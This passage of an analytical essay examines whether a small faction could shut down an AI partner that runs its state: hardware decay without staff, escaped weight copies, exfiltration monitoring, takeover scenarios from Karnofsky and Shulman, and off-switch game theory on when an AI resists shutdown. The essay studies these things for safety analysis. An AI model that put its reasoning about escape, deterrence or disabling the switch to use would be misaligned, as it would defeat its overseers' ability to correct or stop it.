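If armed robots guard the data center, the twelve people may never reach the breakers, but they could still stop supplying it. A data center needs labor, fuel and spare parts, and after some years it needs new chips. By withholding all of these, they might gradually weaken their AI partner without entering the building. This would be slower than cutting the power, and it works only if the AI can't supply itself or find another supplier.

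How much the AI would lose without the faction's help depends on residual human labor, the human work that AI compute still needs to keep running. An AI that needs none is self-sufficient. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines such an AI as a population of AI systems that could survive and keep growing indefinitely without people. It would need its own chips, power plants, factories and robots. No AI is close to this today. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone now would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants, make the replacement parts and build the chips.

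An AI that only has to outlast the faction needs much less. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says automation has reached "adequacy" in an industry once removing all the people no longer cuts output to zero. The same test can be applied to a single data center, which would meet it if the staff left and a tenth of the chips kept running the AI.

### The people at the site and the people behind them

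Large data centers employ few people for their size. The most automated ones have roughly 25 to 40 operators per 100 MW, according to industry benchmarks cited by Latitude Media, an energy news outlet. At that rate, the faction's three sites, which together use about 420 MW, would need 105 to 168 people. They have 60, which is plausible only because the AI's machines already do most of the repairs.

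Published headcounts vary widely, partly because companies count different jobs. Latitude Media lists 73 permanent positions at a large site outside Reno and about 300 planned for a $10 billion Meta campus in Indiana. Quartz (2026) predicts that the largest projects will each keep a few hundred permanent employees. At a site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses Oracle-owned chips, the developers guaranteed only 57 jobs. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that one of the developers expected more than 100, including technicians and gas turbine operators.

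Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, gives a much higher figure, typically more than a thousand workers per site. He is an Oracle executive writing to reassure local communities, and his count includes guards and the staff who order and receive parts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the Abilene site's computing power at the equivalent of about 1,019,000 H100 chips, so even a thousand workers there would mean only one for every thousand or so H100 equivalents.

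A data center depends on many people who work elsewhere. The utility Entergy is building 2.3 gigawatts of gas generation for a Meta campus in Louisiana, and Latitude Media points out that the plant crews will count as Entergy's staff. Data centers also depend on the people who make pumps, transformers and chips. Cotra guesses that today's AI population takes tens of millions of people to sustain, though nobody has mapped the whole supply chain.

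This is a problem for the faction, because the workers it controls most directly are the ones the AI could most easily replace. Sixty people at three known sites do a limited range of jobs. A few hundred reasonably capable robots might take over those jobs long before any robot workforce could run a mine or a chip factory.

### What repair robots can do now

Meta is testing robots for data center maintenance. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) recounts an August 2026 investigation by WIRED, which interviewed current and former Meta workers. At a campus in Altoona, Iowa, a pair of two-armed robots have practiced swapping network cables since June 2025. Meta is also testing a robotic arm that switches servers off and on, and machines at its Prometheus site in Ohio that reseat components by removing them and pushing them firmly back in. Other robots already move heavy racks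 and track inventory at several sites.

The cabling robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. The inventory robots have trouble with corners and loose cables, and their grayscale cameras can't tell a red warning light from a green one. According to tbreak, people have to open doors for some of the machines and walk them between buildings. One worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could do up to 80% of the work in some roles, but Meta hasn't confirmed this. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED there was "no provable working solution" yet.

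A regime could make the job easier for robots by fitting automatic doors, connecting the warning lights to the network and ordering racks with connectors that a clumsy gripper can handle. These changes would look like sensible engineering, but they would also weaken the slow switch by letting the hardware run longer without human workers. The robot arm that restarts servers is a more immediate worry because it can undo some kinds of shutdown by pressing a power button.

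### A decay estimate for the chips

Suppose the sixty staff leave, no robots replace failed parts, and the power and cooling stay on. The best public data for estimating how fast the chips would fail comes from training runs. Thousands of chips work in step during these runs, and a single fault can stop them all, so engineers notice and log nearly every fault.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper about a family of its language models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. The engineers attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs, 91 to the GPUs' memory and 29 to other GPU problems, for a total of 268. The yearly rate is then:

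- 268 ÷ 16,384 = 1.64% in 54 days
- 1.64% × 365 ÷ 54 = 11% a year

For one of the faction's sites, with 100,000 chips, this means about 30 GPU faults a day.

Most of these faults don't destroy a chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Resetting the GPU or rebooting its server usually fixed the problem, and engineers replaced GPUs that kept failing. On average, Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time. An AI with access to the servers' software could do the resets and reboots itself.

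In the 54 days covered by Meta's paper, engineers had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the other problems. Software can handle a dead server by moving its work to a healthy one, but the dead server stays in the rack until somebody fixes it, so the low number of interventions doesn't mean that hardly anything needed repair.

Newer figures from Meta show a lower interruption rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. With eight GPUs per server, the newer rate equals about 10.5 interruptions of all kinds per 100 GPUs a year. Between 37% and 55% of these involved GPUs, depending on how one counts faults in the connections between devices, so the annual GPU fault rate is between 4% and 6%. Even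 this may overcount broken machines, because engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to only seven servers.

However, the same paper says a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. That is nearly three times as many per GPU as in the 32,000-GPU run, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. IBM also seems to have fared worse than Meta. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM's figure of 2–5% hardware failures a month, many of which the vendor had to repair.

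The table gives the share of chips still working under three assumptions, with no repairs and a constant rate of loss.

| Chips lost each year | What this assumes | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Llama 3 fault rate, with about nine faults in ten cleared by a reset | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 5% | Newer Meta fault rate, with every fault permanent | 95% | 86% | 77% |
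| 11% | Llama 3 fault rate, with every fault permanent | 89% | 70% | 56% |

The 11% row is pessimistic for Meta's hardware, but IBM's figures could imply even fewer survivors. If they apply to whole servers and nobody could repair any of them, between 5% and 30% would still be running after five years. Five percent of the faction's 300,000 chips is 15,000, which by the Forethought figures could run anywhere from 120 AI workers to 1.2 million. With 120 workers the AI could barely function as a government, while 1.2 million could still run several ministries.

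The network connecting the chips is fairly durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that about 0.05% of the switches connecting its servers suffer a critical error or crash each month, or roughly 3% over five years. Alibaba connects each server to two switches, so a server stays connected if one of them fails.

AI Impacts gives GPUs a lifetime of five to seven years, which would mean the chips fail at a higher rate as they age. But Latitude Media describes the same period as a replacement cycle, and owners often replace working hardware because newer chips do more with the same electricity. An AI that couldn't get new chips would presumably keep using the old ones until they failed.

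### A data center with nobody in it

In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed steel cylinder holding 855 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and ran them without maintenance until it raised the cylinder two years later. Eight servers had failed, TechRadar reported, or about 0.5% a year. Microsoft said this was one-eighth of the rate it saw on land. Its researchers suspected that the servers lasted longer because the nitrogen filling the cylinder reduced corrosion and no one was there to bump them. The cylinder was designed to run for up to five years without maintenance.

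These were ordinary servers, which run much cooler than racks of AI chips, and their electricity came by cable from a grid that people maintained. The experiment is still the best evidence that computers can be left alone for years if the designers plan for it. Companies are now planning compute that technicians could hardly visit. SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* The satellites would run on sunlight, so people couldn't shut them down by stopping fuel deliveries.

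### Why the cooling would probably fail first

The faction's buildings weren't designed to run unattended, and their chips would probably outlast the equipment around them. Only two of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues sorted by cause came from the cooling system, but Meta has staff who maintain it. Pitcock mentions engineers who repair the electrical, mechanical and cooling systems at Oracle's sites. Without such staff, filters would clog, seals would leak and worn bearings would go unreplaced, so the failure rate recorded with maintenance would no longer be a good guide to how often cooling would fail.

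A pump failure also does more damage than a chip failure, because every chip in a hall shuts down when the hall loses its cooling. Cui and colleagues counted eight system-wide outages on Delta, none of them caused by GPU errors. A tornado disturbed the power in one case, and the others came from the network, file storage and maintenance.

In a simple model, a data hall would probably stop running within three years, while most of its chips still worked. Suppose the hall depends on four systems, such as pumps, chillers, switchgear and controls. Each system has three units and needs two of them to work, and each unit has a 20% chance of failing in any year without maintenance. Each system then has a 90% chance of still working after one year and a 52% chance after three. The hall needs all four systems, so its chance of still running is 64% after one year and 7% after three. On the middle estimate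 in the table, 86% of the chips would still work after three years. The 20% figure is invented, but the chips would outlast the supporting systems at any failure rate close to that.

The AI could slow this decline by running less hardware. If it turned off half the chips, so that one unit in each system was enough, the hall's chance of still running after three years would rise from 7% to 61%. It could also close some halls early and keep their equipment as spares, if it had robots or people who could move the parts. Large sites often have some spare capacity already. Cui and colleagues project that big systems need 5–20% more capacity than they use, to cover GPU failures.

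If the site isn't on the grid, fuel is the first limit. The diesel in the earlier example lasts two days at full load, and a diesel engine running around the clock usually needs an oil change every two or three weeks. Gas turbines can run for months between inspections, and missing an inspection doesn't stop the turbine, though it makes serious damage more likely. A site that still has grid power doesn't need its own fuel or generator maintenance, but it depends on the crews who run the grid, and the faction can't send them home without blacking out the country.

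### When AI might not need people at all

New chips are the last thing the faction could withhold. The AI would need to be almost fully self-sufficient to replace its worn-out chips without human help, and forecasters disagree greatly about when that will be possible.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

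Robots' hands are one reason for the gap. Lee says a human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, and that no humanoid robot on sale comes close. Cotra thinks the robots' software is the bigger problem. If she's right, better AI could make existing robots' bodies much more useful. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

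Lee emphasizes reliability and repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Lee has seen such problems delay robots before. Six years ago he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, and they still aren't. Cotra replies that once good robots are in production and output is doubling every year, people should extrapolate the trend.

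Cotra speaks of needing millions of robots and Lee of 100 million or a billion, but this difference accounts for perhaps seven years of the gap of about forty between them. If factories made 10,000 suitable robots this year and doubled output annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Most of the remaining gap is about when a robot good enough to start the doubling will exist.

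They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of experienced workers. Lee thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that knowledge because doing so would be profitable, and expects later systems to be good at learning by trial and error. AI Impacts adds that an AI would want to test its skills before relying on them, and that people would easily notice such tests. But a faction that had put its AI in charge of industry would not find the tests suspicious, because running them would be part of the AI's job.

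It isn't clear that automating chip plants would pay. Lee doubts that a plant would run much faster without its workers, so the owner might save only their salaries. Clara Collier, who moderates the debate, points out that a shortage of trained people holds back plans to make more chips in America. Cotra adds that the chipmaker TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects from AI companies. Collier and Cotra seem to have the stronger argument as long as demand for AI keeps growing. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. That supports Cotra's view of how fast production would grow after full automation, but it is little help in predicting when full automation will arrive.

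How long the hardware would run without human workers matters somewhat less for a mid-sized country, since its chips come from abroad. The faction could refuse to import any chips, but an AI that handled the country's trade might order them through a front company.

### Workers who take their orders from the AI

Well before robots can do everything, an AI might be able to rely on a limited number of people who follow its instructions. Cotra asks Lee about a population of AIs sustained by a thousand people doing unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and taking directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee agrees that something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because if the AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the job that the robot can't. Cotra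 says she was picturing millions of robots assisted by thousands of people, but Lee still thinks thousands are too few.

Keeping three data centers running for a few years is a much smaller task than sustaining a whole industrial chain. The AI might need only a few dozen people to do it, and they would nominally work for the faction.

The faction would probably struggle to keep the workers loyal. A worker who takes instructions through an earpiece doesn't know what his work is for. When told to reconnect a cable, he can't tell whether he is repairing a pump or restoring a generator that the leader wanted off. He may believe the order comes from the leader. The AI may also control his pay, and it directs the police.

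An experienced engineer has some bargaining power because the site can't easily run without him. He loses that power if the AI can give instructions through an earpiece, because almost anyone can then do the physical work. In a country of 20 million people, the AI would have twenty workers if just one person in a million were willing. In Mohseni's bargaining model, suppliers who are this easy to replace have little leverage, and so does a faction that controls only some of them.

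Withholding labor is also harder than cutting the power. A boycott has to hold every day for months, among everyone the AI might bribe, threaten or fool, whereas cutting the power only requires one technician to open a breaker once. People who live under a new dictatorship and need the wages may keep working, even though refusing takes no special skill and Lee hopes that people wouldn't tolerate being directed like this.

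When Cotra introduced the idea of self-sufficiency, she wrote that AI systems could plausibly take over while still depending on people for important physical tasks. In the debate she adds that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors becomes very important. AI Impacts argues that the chip supply chain is different, because it needs so many people in so many places that an AI would struggle to coerce or persuade them all. Both points seem right. The AI could probably find people to keep its existing chips running much sooner than it could force the world to make new ones, though it might simply buy those.

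The faction's best defense would be to keep some engineers who can run the site without the AI's advice. This would cost very little, but the faction would have to turn down the cheaper and more efficient arrangement every time the AI offered it.

### Leverage over days, months and years

A walkout would do almost nothing in its first few days to a site with grid power. At the Llama 3 rate, a site of 100,000 chips would have about 210 GPU faults in a week, equal to 0.2% of its chips, and most would clear with a reset. If something broke in the cooling plant, the AI could probably lower the load until it found someone to fix it. To gain much leverage within days, the faction would also have to cut the site's power and fuel.

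Over months, a walkout would become a serious threat to a data center designed around human maintenance. A few unrepaired faults in critical equipment could close whole halls while most of the chips still worked. But the AI would anticipate this from the first day of the walkout. It could ration its compute, strip closed halls for parts, hire other people and use its repair robots. I would guess that a current site with no staff and no capable robots would lose most of its capacity within one to three years, and that a few dozen cooperative workers would be enough to prevent this.

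Over a period of years, an AI's need for new chips would in theory be the strongest source of leverage over it. Without replacements, the AI would lose computing power slowly as its chips failed, but it would fall behind foreign rivals much faster. If the world's computing power doubled every ten months, the rate Petrie cites for Nvidia's chips, the AI's share would halve every ten months even if none of its chips failed. That would matter a great deal to an AI that wanted to grow, but it might not matter to one that only wanted to stay in charge of a mid-sized country.

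The threat also has to last long enough to matter. On the middle estimate, the AI would still have 77% of its chips working after five years, and Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist by then. If Lee's median is right, the AI would depend on human chipmakers for decades, but most of them would be in other countries and would have no particular reason to side with the faction.

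## Whether the switch reaches every copy and whether the AI would permit its use

Breakers, licenses and walkouts all act on chips that the faction holds. If the AI partner also runs somewhere else, even a complete shutdown of the three sites would remove most of its capacity without stopping it. The AI might also try to prevent the shutdown. Whether it would want to depends on its goals and on how sure it is of them.

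### What a copy needs besides a file

Running an escaped copy of the weights takes enough chips to hold them in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the one-terabyte model from the earlier example needs at least 13, or in practice two eight-chip servers. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman considers a model with 80 terabytes of weights, which would need about a thousand H100s. The chips also need fast links between them, so the same number scattered across home computers would run the model very slowly.

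Chips that hold the weights can work on many tasks at once. The table uses the Forethought figures to estimate how many AI workers a given number of chips could run.

| H100 equivalents outside the faction's sites | Share of AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Less than 0.0001% | 0.1 to 1,040 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 8 to 80,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.15% | 240 to 2.4 million |
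| 300,000 (as many as the faction has) | 1.5% | 2,400 to 24 million |

These shares are based on a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimates that 12 to 16 million of them were already running. Stanford HAI (2026) gives a similar total of 17.1 million. The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of what was running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the smallest of the five, SpaceXAI, had about 615,000 H100 equivalents, twice as many as the faction.

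Capable hardware is plentiful elsewhere, but almost all of it has owners who pay for the electricity and sell the time. Compute was scarce enough in early 2026 that rental prices rose by about 30%, which gives owners a good reason to notice unpaid use of their chips. Openly renting two eight-chip servers at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $420,000 a year, a trivial sum for a government. Renting as much compute as the faction has would be hard to hide. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for an xAI data center of about that size and part of another. Cost and scarcity therefore limit how large a hidden copy could be, but they don't rule one out.

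The faction would need foreign help to search for copies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If all five searched their machines thoroughly, the other 29% would remain unsearched. That is about 5.8 million H100 equivalents, or 19 times the faction's supply. These companies would have their own reasons to find an intruder, but they might not want to help a group that had just overthrown a government.

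The faction may be unable to switch off some copies, even if the AI has done nothing to spread itself. If the partner began as a commercial model, the company that built it presumably still has the original weights. Foreign spies would also have a strong reason to steal the faction's version. These copies wouldn't necessarily take the partner's side, since the company's version might lack any goals the partner acquired in later training.

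### What the AI would lose on smaller machines

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. The true lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best models with published weights, including ones too big for a gaming GPU, have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. In a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicts that by late 2027 one gaming GPU will run a new, more efficient model that matches GLM 5.2, one of today's largest open models, which is too big to fit on such a GPU.

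If these lags held for the skills needed to run a state, small machines would be a minor worry in the first months after a coup and a bigger one later. For example, if AI became good enough in January to plan a coup, a 12-month lag would mean that a gaming GPU could run an equally capable model the following January. But the tests behind the estimates mostly measure how well a model answers questions, so they may be weak evidence about its ability to govern. A small model would also be a different AI from the partner. Shulman says distillation loses some of a large model's abilities and works best for a narrow job, such as controlling one type of military equipment. A distilled model might not keep the partner's goals either.

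The faction might therefore be able to stop the AI from governing the country, because governing takes many chips and they are hard to replace. But it could never be certain that it had stopped the AI for good, because it would have to prove that nobody anywhere had a stored copy of the full weights.

Even a shutdown that takes seconds won't reach a copy that left a month earlier, so the faction also has to notice an escape quickly. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks in all ten tests and 20 in none. OpenAI, by contrast, said its own system would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A day's warning is enough to prevent some escapes, but the weights could be copied out within minutes over a fast link.

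A limit on outgoing traffic would give more time to respond than a better monitor would. At 10 gigabytes a day, one site would need 100 days to send the weights. Three sites that each sent a third would need 33 days. The limit would be a nuisance for an AI that ran a national government from those sites, and officials would constantly ask for exceptions.

### Karnofsky's argument about a safe headquarters

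In a post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that if AIs were obviously trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The faction is counting on this weakness. The AIs would therefore want an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers, do research and build military equipment. Human allies would be useful because authorities might not recognize a threat in a building that officially belonged to people. Some allies might help because the AIs had deceived or threatened them, and others because the AIs had sincerely promised to treat them well.

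He doesn't assume that AIs are far more intelligent than people, because large numbers of them would be enough. He calculates from Cotra's work that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies for about a year. A headquarters could grow until people hesitated to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many fairly small countries.

The faction's three sites are already close to such a headquarters, because a government with borders and police protects them from everyone except the faction. The partner faces a threat only from twelve people and whoever still takes orders from them, whereas Karnofsky's AIs face one from every authority that might find them. Believing it was protecting itself, the faction would have done much of the work needed to protect the AI from shutdown.

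Karnofsky's scenario is most dangerous if AIs across the world cooperate, including the ones people use to defend themselves. That assumption fits the faction's case less well. An AI partner that reached a foreign data center might find it guarded by systems that another company had trained. Unless those systems were copies of the same model, or had similar goals for some other reason, they might have no reason to help the AI partner and might report it.

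### Shulman's account, applied to a ruling faction

Shulman thinks people could lose the contest early, when AIs gain control of the software meant to monitor and restrain them. People might not notice, because the reports would still be good. They could still destroy the servers until the AI either had infrastructure that could survive independently or controlled human society. Large server farms are few and easy to find, so he expects an AI in this position to keep quiet while people go on building things for it.

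The AI partner's control of society is a more urgent danger to the faction than its self-sufficiency, which may be decades away if Lee is right. Because the AI already runs much of the state, the period in which people could safely attack its servers might end within months of the coup. To prolong that period, the faction would need a force that could destroy three buildings without using anything the AI runs, such as a few artillery crews with their own radios and paper maps. Fixed buildings in friendly territory are among the easiest military targets, but the crews would have to fire before the robot police reached them.

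Shulman then says that an AI could promise advanced technology to other governments that had fallen behind, in return for server farms under its control. Patel hopes no government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replies that the AI could provide some benefits that a government could verify immediately, and that each government would worry about another taking the deal first.

Few states could offer the AI much compute. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at about 11%, measured by electrical power. If either share is roughly right, replacing the faction's 300,000 chips would take between a tenth and a seventh of China's compute. China would be slow to make more, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei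 will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling helps somewhat, and *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia, or about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each.

A rival state would therefore be unlikely to replace the compute the AI lost in a shutdown, but it could easily provide a thousand chips, and might do so to study an AI that had conquered a country. That state would then face the same problem as the faction, keeping the AI in check, though in a milder form because its own people would still run the building that housed the chips.

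Shulman's last step is deterrence, in which an AI that could threaten mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon, might make governments afraid to destroy its servers. Patel objects that a government should accept even terrible losses rather than lose all power to the AI. Shulman answers that the government's leaders would be choosing between certain death now and promises that might turn out to be true. He thinks the threat could hold off many countermeasures but wouldn't be enough for a takeover by itself. Threatening the AI in return might not work as well, because it may not care about losing individual copies as long as some survive.

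A faction of twelve people is easier to deter than a nation, and an AI that directs the police outside their homes wouldn't need a weapon of mass destruction to deter them. But a threat to retaliate for a shutdown works only if something can still carry it out afterwards, such as another copy, a human ally or a robot with standing orders. If the switch reached all of these, nothing would be left to retaliate once the faction used it. The AI might therefore value a small surviving copy more for the threats it made possible than for the work it did.

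In 2023 Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five. One reason he didn't put it higher was that AIs plotting a takeover would have to keep producing work that satisfied human evaluators, which he thinks would make their position far harder than that of any human conspiracy. The faction would get less of this protection than an AI company, because it has few experts who could judge the work.

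### Last-resort measures against copies around the world

If copies had already spread widely, no breaker in the faction's country would be enough to stop the AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND examined three things the United States might do alone and at short notice. He assumed an AI so dangerous that the government would accept severe damage to stop it.

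The first option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The pulse could induce up to 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, but a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to a tenth, and many data centers have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Nobody can know beforehand how much equipment would fail. The pulse would probably do more damage to power grids, which people also need, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

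Shutting down the internet would avoid the nuclear risk, but no single organization could do it. Traffic passes through more than a thousand exchange points, and companies had built or planned more than 600 undersea cables by early 2025. The United States has more influence over the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve operators of the system's root servers are based there. But stored copies of the addresses would keep the system working for a while, and an AI might not need the names at all. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organize the rest of the response without the internet.

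Vermeer's third option is specialized AI. One type would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while another would hunt down and delete its copies. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter that people kept under tight control might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and a stronger one might itself escape control.

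He left out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, which he writes would probably be better when authorities can identify specific targets. This is encouraging for the faction as long as the AI stays at the three sites. If it doesn't, a mid-sized country without nuclear weapons couldn't use the first option, and with the second it could at most cut off its own territory. The third might suit it better, because a successful shutdown would free 300,000 chips for a hunter AI, while the escaped copies would have to compete for computing power elsewhere. But the faction would need a second AI that it trusted, and people who could set it up without the first one's help.

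A RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that a late response would be hard. Participants played senior security officials advising the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four runs, many said that current capabilities wouldn't be enough and that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so far. They also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. These are opinions from an invented crisis, so they are weak evidence of how a real one would go. Still, if an AI attack came from the faction's country, foreign governments might well blame the faction.

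### When an AI would leave the switch alone

All of this matters less if the AI is willing to be switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot would allow it. The robot wants whatever its human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the plan or switch the robot off.

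Suppose the AI partner wants to merge two ministries. It thinks the merger has a 60% chance of gaining the leader 10 points and a 40% chance of losing him 10. The leader knows which would happen and chooses correctly.

| What the AI does | If the merger is good for the leader (60%) | If it is bad for him (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
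| Waits for the leader | +10, because he allows it | 0, because he switches the AI off | +6 |

The AI does best by waiting for the leader to decide, because he will stop it only if the merger would hurt him, and the AI doesn't want to hurt him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with these aims never does worse by letting a perfectly rational human decide whether to stop it, and does strictly better if it thinks its plan could either help or hurt the human.

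The result weakens once the leader makes mistakes. With equal stakes, as in the example, the AI gains by waiting only if the leader is right more often than the AI expects its own plan to be. He has to be right more than 60% of the time if the AI is 60% sure of its plan, more than 95% if it is 95% sure, and always if it is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch. A very capable AI partner might come to see the twelve in much the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off-switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

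In the example, the leader knows whether the merger is good for him, but in practice the AI would know far more about the ministries than he does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI with information the human lacks may avoid shutdown even when it is trying to help a perfectly rational person. Limited communication between the two can even make the AI defer less. The original game also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from his use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. An AI that runs the regime's surveillance would have many such sources.

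The faction could try to train its AI to be less sure of itself, but an AI that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies chooses worse actions, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. A government has many possible actions, and a faction that wanted fast decisions would be tempted to train the uncertainty away.

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI wants to serve the leader. A misaligned AI that was sure of its own aims would judge the merger by how well it served those aims. Suppose the merger is certainly worth 10 points to the AI, and the AI expects a 40% chance that the leader will stop it. Letting the leader decide is then worth 6 points on average, while preventing the shutdown is worth 10. The leader's choice gives this AI no useful information about its goal, so the AI has no reason to welcome the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues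 that an agent has a reason to avoid human vetoes if it treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention as mere interference. In safety tests, AI models have sometimes acted to avoid being shut down, a result that an opinion piece in *Fortune* (2026) mentions in its starkest form.

An AI that is sure of its aims might still allow a shutdown if resisting were risky enough. Suppose the risk that resistance fails and the faction deletes the weights lowers the average value of resisting from 10 points to 5. Resisting is then worth less than the 6 points the AI gets by waiting. If better access to the building shrank that reduction to 3 points, resisting would be worth 7 and the AI would resist. Keeping people at the breakers and the AI's software out of the wiring therefore makes resistance less likely to succeed and so less likely to happen.

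The AI's choice also depends on how likely it thinks the leader is to use the switch. If it put the chance at 1% instead of 40%, resisting would gain it only a tenth of a point. That wouldn't be worth even a small risk, so the AI could leave the switch working.

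## Whether the faction could afford to switch off an AI it depends on

An AI that thinks its leader will almost never use the off-switch has little reason to disable it. The AI could easily be right, because even a shutdown that worked perfectly would badly weaken the leader. If the AI runs the police, the army and the ministries, the twelve people who turn it off leave themselves defenseless against everyone they overthrew.

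### What would stop along with the AI

Once the three sites in the invented case are shut down, the ministries can't pay wages or pensions, and nobody in the capital knows what is happening in the provinces. The police robots might go on patrolling until they need charging or repair, but the leader can't send them to a crowd gathering outside his house. His opponents lose much less, because a dismissed army officer with two hundred supporters and some rifles doesn't need a data center.

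If the faction switched off an AI that ran its police and army, it would lose both. When Montreal's police went on strike for about 16 hours in October 1969, robbers hit six banks and looters broke into more than a hundred shops before soldiers and provincial police restored order. The faction would have no soldiers to call in. It would also look weak. If bystanders join whoever seems to be winning, as Singh argues, they could side against a government whose computers have all stopped, even if the leader gave the order himself.

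Large outages give some idea of the disruption that switching off the AI could cause. In November 2026 Microsoft 365, which includes email and other office software, failed for just under 24 hours. *Did AI break the internet this month?* (Hardy, 2026) cites problems in at least 74 countries and territories, and on the second day the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes further trouble at JP Morgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency within about a week. The Trump administration saw no sign that the failures were connected. No government fell, but police and soldiers kept working during the outages.

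Recovery can take far longer than the original fault. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which had to be repaired by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, even though it was restoring its old systems and had staff who knew them. The faction would have to govern without the AI it had just switched off, which had also done most of the repairs.

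### A threat that would ruin the person who made it

A threat works best when the other side believes it, because then nobody has to carry it out. If the AI refuses to give way, the leader must either back down or switch it off and wreck his own regime. His earlier threat won't influence an AI that can predict which he will choose.

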